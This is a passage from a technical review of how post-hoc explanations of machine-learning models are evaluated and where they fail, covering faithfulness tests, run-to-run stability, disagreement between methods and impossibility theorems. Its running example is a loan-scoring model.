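But some questions require unrealistic copies. An auditor could distinguish the bank that used income from the one that used home ownership only by asking about low-income homeowners, who did not exist in that population. Studying a hypothetical change or testing a model on strange data also requires unusual inputs. Burger therefore recommends choosing inputs to suit the question and stating the choice, and notes that impossible copies alone do not prove a surrogate inaccurate.

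### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test checks an explanation without a surrogate. The analyst replaces the feature that the explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, then the next highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a neutral input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. A random order is a useful control. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tested explanations of a weather model's output for Hurricane Laura, compared the explanations' rankings with a random order and an order based on the size of the input values.

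For the loan applicant with all three advantages, deletion changes a "yes" to a "no", and insertion starts from someone with no advantages. Two rankings give these scores:

| Ranking | After each deletion | Average | After each insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, record | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.667 |
| Income, record, debt | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.533 |

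A low average is better for deletion and a high one for insertion. Of the six possible rankings, a different one scores best on each test. The best ranking for deletion puts the clean record above low debt, because low debt has no effect once the high income is removed. The best ranking for insertion puts low debt above the clean record, because the high income is already in place when low debt is added.

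*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that both tests use only the order of the features. An explanation that gave low debt 0.28 or 0.06 instead of its Shapley value of 0.1875 would get the same result, as long as debt still ranked between income and the record. The tests can also favour different styles of image explanation. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), spread-out maps of important regions did better on insertion and sharper maps did better on deletion.

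Deletion and insertion scores may partly reflect the model's confidence. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), image classifiers trained to resist deliberate tampering generally scored better than ordinary ones on deletion and worse on insertion. A less confident classifier starts from a lower probability, which improves its deletion score even if the explanation is poor.

A more basic problem is that deletion produces inputs unlike any the model was trained on. If a classifier has seen only complete photographs and an analyst covers part of one with grey, the classifier's output may fall because the covered part mattered or because the picture looks strange. A test called ROAR retrains the model on altered inputs to separate these causes, but *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) objects that this no longer evaluates the explanation of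 the original model. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a later test called ROAD fills in the missing areas instead of retraining, and its developers found that the shape of a deleted area can reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model, which an outside auditor cannot do if they can only send queries.

The choice of replacement value can also change which explanation method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods with over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on whether the replacement was noise, a single colour or a scrambled patch. The paper proves that this can happen even with a linear model. If a feature has weight w and value x, setting it to zero lowers the output by wx, while adding a random number between 0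 and 1 changes it by w/2 on average. Ranking features by wx is therefore ideal for the first test, and ranking them by w is ideal for the second.

Insertion gave more stable rankings because about 80% of its score came from steps at which the image was still far from normal. This is worrying because methods scored well if they quickly made the image look ordinary to the network. Picard and colleagues also found that replacements that removed more information tended to produce stranger images. They designed a replacement that eases this trade-off, but building it requires access to the network's internals.

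### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named features), where higher is better

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the named features), where lower is better

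infidelity = the average of (predicted change − actual change)² over random perturbations, where lower is better

The predicted change in the last line is the sum of each feature's contribution multiplied by how much that feature changed.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict, as the loan example shows. Suppose one explanation of the score of 0.9 names only low debt and another names only the clean record. Removing low debt lowers the score by 0.5, while removing the record lowers it by 0.1, so the first explanation does better on comprehensiveness. The second does better on sufficiency, because keeping only the record leaves a score of 0.2 and keeping only low debt leaves 0.1.

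Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither criterion is correct in general, because a list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that the model's output depends on those features, or that they are enough to produce it. Which meaning applies has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules forbids omitting any of them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, then reports the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that using this procedure amounts to choosing one particular measure of faithfulness, and that the legal setting justifies only some of the choices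 within that measure.

### Models whose workings are known

Researchers who build a model themselves can compare an explanation with what the model does. The 2016 test of LIME on small decision trees and regressions was an early example. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built neural networks by hand that each performed one simple kind of calculation. The table shows the average squared error of three model-agnostic methods, including one that estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the features.

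| What the network computes | LIME | KernelSHAP | Sampled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Weights that depend on another feature | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Features that cancel others | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| "And" | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |

All three methods explained the weighted sum correctly and made errors when features interacted. Since KernelSHAP and the sampling method estimate the same Shapley values, KernelSHAP's larger errors probably come from too few queries.

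Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. For the version that did this most reliably, removing one word at a time gave the trigger word all the credit. LIME gave it 37% and KernelSHAP 14%.

Knowing the model doesn't fully determine the right answer. Lee and colleagues calculated the "true" contributions by replacing features with a baseline value, usually zero. In the loan example, this method would give low debt a contribution of 0.5, twice its Shapley value when the comparison is an applicant with no advantages. These tests are most conclusive when features don't interact, or when a feature has no effect and should receive zero.

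### Whether the measures agree

Researchers can test the measures of faithfulness in the same way, by applying them to explanations whose quality they already know. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on images of simple shapes and read the explanations directly from the trees. They tested four measures, including infidelity, and even the best was 30% off the score a perfect explanation should get. They conclude that the measures are too unreliable for real use.

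That conclusion depends on the explanations being perfect. Each one listed the pixels tested on the path through the tree, weighted by how well each test had separated the training data. As in the loan trees, a path can include a test that was not a reason for the decision. A test that separates the training data well may also have little effect on a particular prediction. Some of the 30% may therefore be due to flaws in these explanations.

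To test measures without needing a perfect explanation, Selbæk and Hammer damaged existing explanations and checked whether each measure gave the original a better score. One kind of damage shuffled each feature's effects among its values, so the effect of a high income might be assigned to a low one. Their own measure, which rebuilds the model's predictions, scored the original better 99.5% of the time. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether replacing features with larger contributions changes the output more, did so 99.8% of the time.

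The original scored better on infidelity only 35% of the time. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to shuffling, which keeps the sizes of the effects, and infidelity mostly tests those sizes. The formula may also be a poor match for SHAP. It multiplies each contribution by the change in the feature, which makes sense if the contributions are slopes, but SHAP's are already amounts.

When Sarpong and Commey used the measures to rank four explanation methods for the same model and data, the rankings agreed only moderately. Their own measure had a correlation of 0.45 with a measure called faithfulness correlation. They cite earlier research in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another, and they recommend reporting several measures and the disagreements between them.

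*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement when it compared 13 explanation methods for models that read documents, using eight data sets and 17 measures of faithfulness and other qualities. Several of the faithfulness measures agreed moderately or strongly, but infidelity was again unreliable, as was a measure called monotonicity. The most faithful method overall was occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. Many faithfulness measures also remove parts of the input, so they may favour occlusion, and they may agree partly because they share the same weaknesses.

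## Whether the explanation stays the same

An explanation can pass a faithfulness test and still change when someone reruns the method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that confidently refuses an applicant. In one run, SHAP ranked the size of the loan, its duration and the applicant's existing credit lines highest. In another run on the same model and applicant, it ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. An applicant who wanted to know what to improve would get unrelated advice from the two runs.

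A new random sample is one of five changes that can alter an explanation.

| What changes | A way to measure the effect |
|---|---|
| The random sample | Overlap of the top-ranked features in two runs |
| The input, slightly | Largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input |
| The method's settings | How often the top feature changes, and how far the coefficients move |
| The explanation method | Agreement on the top features, their order and their signs |
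| The model, at similar accuracy | Correlation between the two rankings of features |

### A new random sample

If two lists of the top three features have two in common, their overlap is 2/3. Hwang and colleagues use a related measure, the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the listed features that appear in only one list. Here it is 2/4 = 0.5. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use cosine similarity, which is 1 if the coefficients in one run are proportional to those in the other. It can stay close to 1 despite changes that a reader would notice. For example, the contributions 0.30, 0.29 and 0.05 have a similarity of 0.999 with 0.29, 0.30 and 0.05, although the top feature has changed.

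In the loan example, random sampling can change the order of the factors. When the applicant with all three advantages is compared with all applicants, income contributes 0.2875 to the score and debt contributes 0.1875. If the analyst instead compares this applicant with a random sample of 100 people, debt ranks above income in about 1% of runs, rising to about 12% with a sample of 25. The order would change more often if the true contributions were closer together.

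Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times, using a new set of 100 comparison people each time. For a neural network trained on the records of 36,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller data sets, one feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. Because the borrower data had only ten features, SHAP could evaluate every combination of them, so the variation came from the choice of comparison people. Hwang and colleagues think the order changed often because many features contributed similar amounts. For several models of the borrower data, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones.

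### A slightly different input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how sharply an explanation changes between neighbouring inputs:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

E(x) is the list of contributions for x, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. L is called a local Lipschitz estimate, after a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. If the features are categories, such as the type of a criminal charge, small changes make little sense, so x′ ranges only over real cases. No value of L is right for every purpose, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use L to compare methods.

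In one study, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a neural network their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs. In the same study, adding faint noise to pictures of handwritten digits barely changed the network's probabilities but did change the explanations, especially LIME's.

Random sampling also affects the estimate. If two runs on the same applicant differ by 0.02 by chance, comparing inputs that are 0.001 apart gives a ratio of 20, even if the model treats both inputs identically. An analyst should therefore first rerun the method on the original input to measure how much its explanations vary by chance.

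A large value of L is sometimes correct. Suppose the bank counts incomes of £30,000 or more as high. Switching debt from high to low adds nothing to the score of an applicant who earns £29,900, but adds 0.5 for one who earns £30,100. A faithful account of what each applicant could change must therefore differ sharply between the two. A method that gave them similar explanations would mislead at least one of them.

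Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. They would include the noise in an explanation meant for debugging, but leave it out of one meant to help people understand the subject of the images. An auditor needs the first version, because the classifier's reliance on noise is the fault the auditor is trying to find.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that L is at most s/(2σ) for one version of LIME, where s is the model's steepest slope and σ is the spread of the altered copies. Explanations of steeper models can therefore change faster. Doubling the spread halves the limit, but the explanation then describes a larger neighbourhood.

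A program that gave every applicant the same explanation would have L = 0 and a cosine similarity of 1, no matter how unfaithful the explanation was. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found a milder case on the California Housing data. The linear surrogate had a similarity of 0.999 between runs, compared with 0.973 for the neural decision tree, which was far more faithful.

### Different settings

Burger's third experiment separated the effect of random sampling from the effect of how a method makes its altered copies. The black box was a random forest trained on six features from US census records. For each of 250 people, Burger drew 1,500 copies from the 150 most similar training records and fitted a linear surrogate with LIME's procedure. Burger then changed only how the copies were drawn. Shuffling a feature among the copies kept its values but broke its link with the other features. The last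 column gives the surrogate's squared disagreement with the forest on the 50 most similar people in the test set.

| How the copies were made | Top feature changed | Distance between coefficients | Disagreement with the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | – | – | 0.00642 |
| New sample drawn the same way | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.00642 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.00641 |
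| Categories shuffled | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.00658 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.00656 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.01718 |

Random sampling alone changed the top feature in 8.0% of cases, so shuffling all the features added about 12 percentage points, but it hardly affected fidelity. With LIME's own sampler, the top feature changed in nearly every case, and the explanations fitted the forest much less well.

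The 90.0% compares LIME's sampler with the original sample, so it doesn't mean LIME's top feature changes between runs. LIME's sampler bases its copies on the whole training set, while the test used people similar to the person in question. That difference probably explains part of the extra error. Burger notes that the samplers differ in several ways and doesn't single out a cause.

The loan shows how surrogates with different coefficients can fit equally well. Suppose that 45% of the people in a neighbourhood have both a high income and low debt, 45% have neither, 5% have only the high income and 5% have only the low debt. Two possible surrogates are

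0.1 + 0.6 I + 0.1 D + 0.1 R

0.1 + 0.3 I + 0.4 D + 0.1 R

Both surrogates give the bank's exact score for the 90% of people who have both advantages or neither. For someone with only a high income, they are wrong by 0.4 and 0.1 respectively, and for someone with only low debt, by 0.1 and 0.4. Their average squared error is therefore the same, 0.0085. But one surrogate makes income six times as important as debt, and the other makes debt more important than income. People with only one advantage could help separate the two effects, but they are rare, and no linear surrogate can match the bank's score for everyone because income and debt interact.

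Explanations of image models also change with the settings. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) replaced one patch of a radar image at a time to explain a network that finds floods. They varied the patches' size and shape and tried five kinds of replacement. Some combinations gave contradictory maps of which areas helped or hindered the prediction. Water looks dark in radar images, so filling a patch with the darkest value can add water to the picture instead of removing information. A large patch over a narrow river also covers its banks, so its score combines the effects of both. Schlegel and Hänsch put more trust in patterns that persist across settings, which is a sensible check, although several settings can share the same error.

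### Different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what signs. The researchers turned these criteria into measures, including:

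feature agreement = the share of the top k features that appear in both lists

rank agreement = the share that appear in both lists at the same position

sign agreement = the share that appear in both lists with the same sign

For the loan, LIME with equal weights gives coefficients of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10, and the Shapley values are 0.2875, 0.1875 and 0.05. The two explanations agree perfectly on all three measures, although none of the numbers match.

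Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used enough samples that adding more made little difference, so chance can explain little of the disagreement. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images divided into the same regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95. Feature agreement was also fairly high on data about criminal defendants, but that test compared the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average.

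In a separate study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%) and that an explanation matched their intuition (32%). Relying on intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

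Many of these conflicts may not be real disagreements. Sarpong and Commey point out that a gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to match. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and their rules for filling in missing features. The next step is to estimate each method's sampling error with a larger run. A conflict counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

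*GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. Dividing the loan applicants by income would create such regions. Among people with high incomes, the bank's formula is 0.3 + 0.1 R + 0.5 D, so LIME gives debt a coefficient of 0.5 at any width. This split removes conflicts caused by interactions, but correlated features can still cause conflicts.

### Equally accurate models

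A lender usually has several models to choose from, and the choice can change the reasons an applicant receives. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets. The study used only test cases that all five models put in the same class, and compared the SHAP rankings for each pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

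Some of the differences involved sensitive features. For 200 people in census data, a tree-based model and the logistic regression made the same predictions about income. The tree-based model's top features were typically marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag only the logistic regression.

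The models Thackshanaramana calls "prediction-equivalent" agree only on the class. One might give an applicant a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99. They compute different functions, so their explanations can differ and both be correct. The comparison also used different versions of SHAP for the trees and the logistic regression, which may have widened the gap. When LIME explained all the models on five data sets, the gap between the two averages was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear surrogates, which make different models look more alike.

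*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that different families of classifiers rely on different features when no single feature dominates. To identify unreliable cases, Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlation between explanations over all pairs of models. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. Because the score requires several models, a lender could calculate it while choosing one, but an outside auditor who can query only the final model could not.

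### What the remedies remove

Taking more samples reduces only the variation due to chance. Halving the error takes four times as many ordinary random samples. The guarantee that *GLIME* (2023) proves for LIME is as impractical as the earlier one for text, because each extra feature multiplies the number of copies it requires by at least 16. *S-LIME* (2021) takes a more practical approach, using statistical tests to decide when it has enough copies for repeated runs to agree.

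An analyst can also avoid random variation by reusing the same random seed, which makes every run identical but doesn't remove any error in that one sample. Another way is to use existing training cases instead of random copies, though *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate may then fit poorly where training cases are scarce.

Hwang and colleagues tested a related shortcut, which replaces the comparison population with 100 representative points. Repeated runs then hardly differed. On the borrower data, however, the resulting contributions were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-population values as those from random samples. The representative points form a different baseline, so the method converges to different values.

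*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) keeps the random variation and reports its size. Its Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP give each contribution an interval, such as a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The analyst can keep sampling until the intervals are narrow enough. But each interval applies to only one choice of settings. In the loan example, the interval for low debt would shrink towards 0.25 with equal weights and towards 0.40 with the narrower neighbourhood, and neither interval would show that the other settings give a different result.

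Averaging over runs also removes only chance variation. If SHAP evaluates every set of features, the average of five runs with 100 comparison people each is the same as the result of one run with all 500. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well, which could mean telling an applicant that income ranked first in seven out of ten runs. Repeated runs can take a long time, since one run over 9,000 borrowers took them about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

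None of these remedies resolves a conflict between methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it. A developer could do this before release, but an auditor has to explain the model as it is. Agreement also doesn't prove that either method is faithful, since both could be wrong in the same way.

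## What has been proved about the limits

Larger samples and better settings remove some errors from an explanation, but other problems would remain even if the analyst could compute it exactly. Researchers have proved several theorems about these remaining problems. Most of the theorems concern what a reader can infer from an explanation about the model's other outputs, such as the score an applicant would get with a higher income.

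### Two lenders with the same explanation

Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone, and every income from £0 to £100,000 is equally common. Each lender's score rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 0.6, then falls in a straight line back to 0. The score peaks at £60,000 for the first lender and at £40,000 for the second.

| Lender | £0 | £40,000 | £50,000 | £60,000 | £100,000 | Average over all applicants |
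|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

An applicant who earns £50,000 scores 0.5 with both lenders. Income is the only feature, so its Shapley value is the score minus the average, which is +0.2 in both cases. A pay rise of £5,000 would raise the score to 0.55 with the first lender and lower it to 0.45 with the second. The applicant can't tell from the explanation whether the pay rise would raise or lower the score.

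*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such pairs exist for any attribution method that is complete and linear, provided the class of possible models is rich enough. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's contribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties.

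The theorem considers an analyst who must decide between two descriptions of the model near the applicant, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". The analyst may use any rule that turns contributions into an answer. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest chance of answering "rises" when that is true, and the sensitivity its lowest chance of answering "falls" when that is true. Then

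specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. So in the worst case, no rule based on the contributions beats one that ignores them.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class contains models that behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can usually represent such functions. To construct a pair, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the applicant and tilt a line further away. This changes the average and therefore the contribution, which they can set to any value. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

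A contribution of zero is also ambiguous. If a third lender's score rose in a straight line with income from 0 to 1, its average would be 0.5. Income would contribute nothing for the applicant on £50,000, whose score would equal that average, but a pay rise would still raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

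In fairness to the method, a Shapley value compares the applicant with other people and was never meant to predict the effect of a pay rise, but many readers use it for that. The mistake can also happen with ordinary models. Suppose f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square between 0.5 and 1. At x = 1, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least 28% of these curves.

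The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether a feature's contribution showed which direction to change the feature in, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

Part of SHAP's failure comes from the test using only the sign and size of the contributions. For the third lender, an applicant on £30,000 receives −0.2 for income, which the test would wrongly treat as evidence that earning more lowers the score. The applicant's income is £20,000 below average, so someone who knew that the score followed a straight line could divide −0.2 by −£20,000 and recover the correct slope. The experiments therefore show that a common way of interpreting SHAP is unreliable,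 but not that the contributions contain no information about trained models.

### Asking the model directly

A single query about an income of £55,000 would distinguish the first two lenders. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model until the answers settle it.

They prove a guarantee for the question of whether a feature affects the output at all within a given range. The analyst queries the model at n random values in that range and flags the feature if the output moves. A feature with no effect never gets flagged. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and can't change faster than L per unit, then

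chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose a lender's score changes by at most 0.01 per £1,000, and an applicant wants to know whether it changes by 0.02 or more over the next £10,000 of income. A change of that size takes at least £2,000 to build up and another £2,000 to disappear, so it affects at least £4,000 of the range. Each query detects it with probability 0.4, and five queries with probability 0.92. (If the change peaks at the very end of the range, only one side of it counts, and the chance per query is 0.2.)

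The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to check, with a sensitivity above 90%, whether ten pixels of a possible watermark affect an image model. An auditor may be able to run that many, but an applicant would rarely be allowed to. The guarantee also depends on knowing L.

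### Credit for an irrelevant feature

Another criticism of Shapley values uses a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if fixing their values keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other features take. Such a set corresponds to an anchor with a precision of 1. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the bank's approved applicant, high income and low debt form the only minimal sufficient set, so the clean record is irrelevant to the approval.

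Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that Shapley values can give more credit to an irrelevant feature than to a relevant one. A small example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) has only two features. In loan terms, the four possible scores are:

| Applicant | Low debt | High debt |
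|---|---|---|
| With a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| Without a guarantor | 1.5 | −0.5 |

All four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 0.75. An applicant with a guarantor and low debt scores 1, and would score 1 with high debt too. The guarantor alone is therefore sufficient, and debt is irrelevant. The Shapley values average over two orders:

| Order | Average score after each step | Guarantor | Low debt |
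|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, debt | 0.75, 1, 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Debt, guarantor | 0.75, 1.25, 1 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.25 |

The guarantor determines the score but receives no credit, because its effects in the two orders cancel. Debt receives all the credit because it matters for people without a guarantor. Létoffé and colleagues also describe examples in which the output is continuous and its rate of change is limited, so smoothness doesn't rule out the problem.

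An irrelevant feature can also have the largest Shapley value in a yes/no classifier. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), a classifier with four yes/no features answers "yes" if the fourth is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, it answers "no", and the first three are enough to determine that answer, whatever the fourth is. Yet the first three have Shapley values of about −0.12 each, while the fourth has the largest value, 0.17. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this can happen with any number of features from four upwards.

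Less has been proved about how often this happens. With four features, the proved minimum is one function, out of 65,536 possible, for which an irrelevant feature is ranked above a relevant one. With ten features, the minimum is about 2²⁴⁷ out of 2¹⁰²⁴, which is still a tiny share. The true counts may be far higher, and an earlier search of small functions by the same researchers found such faults to be fairly common. But a count of all possible functions doesn't show how often trained models behave this way.

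The definition of irrelevance is also open to dispute. The bank's refused applicant had a high income and high debt. High debt alone is sufficient for refusal, so income is irrelevant by this definition. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the Shapley values are +0.125 for income and −0.375 for debt. Huang and Marques-Silva would count the +0.125 as a fault. Yet a high income makes approval more likely when the debt is unknown, and an applicant might want to know that income counted in their favour. The guarantor example is more damaging, because anyone reading that explanation would focus on debt, and changing debt alone would not change the decision.

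### Replacing the average

These researchers first blamed Shapley values themselves. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept fundamentally flawed when used for explanation, and suggested that the calculation counts sets of features it should leave out. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) instead blamed v, the function that gives each set of features a value by averaging over the missing ones, which meant that Shapley's formula could be kept if v were changed.

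Their later work uses this replacement:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the guarantor example, every set that contains the guarantor has a value of 1 and every other set has a value of 0, so the guarantor receives 1 and debt receives 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) relates this to measures of voting power, in which a voter earns credit by turning a losing coalition into a winning one. A feature receives zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

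The new scores measure something narrower than the old ones. For the bank's approved applicant, they are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for the record. An applicant with none of the advantages gets the same scores, even though approval requires both high income and low debt, while either low income or high debt is enough for refusal. The scores also don't show whether a feature helped or hurt. If the analyst explains the model's exact output of 0.9 instead of the approval, only all three features together are enough to determine it, so each gets 1/3. With a tolerance of 0.1, the scores return to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

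Checking sufficiency is hard without access to the model's internals. A program called nuSHAP can do it using only a sample of inputs and outputs, and counts a set of features as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample. This is risky when the sample is small compared with the number of possible inputs. If nobody else in the sample has an income of exactly £31,250, that income alone counts as sufficient for any decision.

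Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings. Average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. Their claim that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods is too strong given the iris result. The low agreement on the other data sets confirms that averaging and sufficiency are different questions, but doesn't establish which one a reader is asking.

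### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an explanation gives the reader any information beyond the prediction. The reader starts with a class of models, any of which could be the real one, such as all decision trees with at most five levels. Learning the prediction for one input rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more.

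The researchers then draw a random sample of other inputs and consider every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give on that sample. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it rules out at least one combination that the prediction alone allows. It is uninformative if it almost never rules one out, however large the sample. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

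Suppose the reader knows that a score is a straight-line function of income and equals 0.5 at £50,000. The score at £80,000 could still take many values. If the explanation gives the gradient as 0.01 per £1,000, the score at £80,000 must be 0.8, so the explanation is informative.

Now suppose the line may have tiny wiggles that never move the score by more than 0.001. One possibility, with x in thousands of pounds, is

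score = 0.01x − 0.001 sin(100(x − 50))

At £50,000 the gradient is 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, which suggests that the score falls steeply as income rises, but the score at £80,000 is still within 0.001 of 0.8. There is almost always a small gap between the applicant and the nearest sampled input. A wiggle in the model's output inside that gap can produce any gradient without changing the output for anyone in the sample, so the gradient cannot rule out any set of outputs for the sample.

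Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope | Functions with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| SHAP, with marginal averaging | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a maximum depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if precision is below 1 | Trees with a maximum depth; trees of any depth, if precision is exactly 1 |
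| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions, if a nearer counterfactual may exist | Trees with a maximum depth; all the classes on the left, if it is the nearest |

The SHAP result holds because, apart from the average output over the whole population, SHAP uses only inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a randomly chosen person almost never shares a value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give that person any score by placing a tiny leaf around them, and still produce the same SHAP values for the applicant.

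This argument doesn't apply to the bank with three yes/no features, where seven of the eight kinds of applicant share at least one value with any given applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for similar functions that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid. SHAP becomes uninformative again if two features are always equal in the data and the reader already knows the average score, because adjusting the model's outputs for combinations that never occur can then produce any SHAP values.

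Nearest counterfactuals and anchors with perfect precision are exceptions because they establish the decision for everyone in a region. If the nearest counterfactual is £10,000 away, everyone who differs from the applicant by less than that gets the same decision. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 doesn't establish the decision for any particular person who satisfies the rule.

Both exceptions are hard to use with queries alone. Sampling can't distinguish a precision of 1 from 0.99999, and most search methods can't prove that no nearer counterfactual exists. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors the proof requires that the rules don't overlap.

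### From theorems to trained models

An informative explanation has to exclude something with certainty, which is a strict standard. By this standard, an anchor with a precision of 0.95 is uninformative for deep trees, although most people would find it informative that a randomly chosen applicant who satisfies it has a 95% chance of getting the same decision. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work, and they accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

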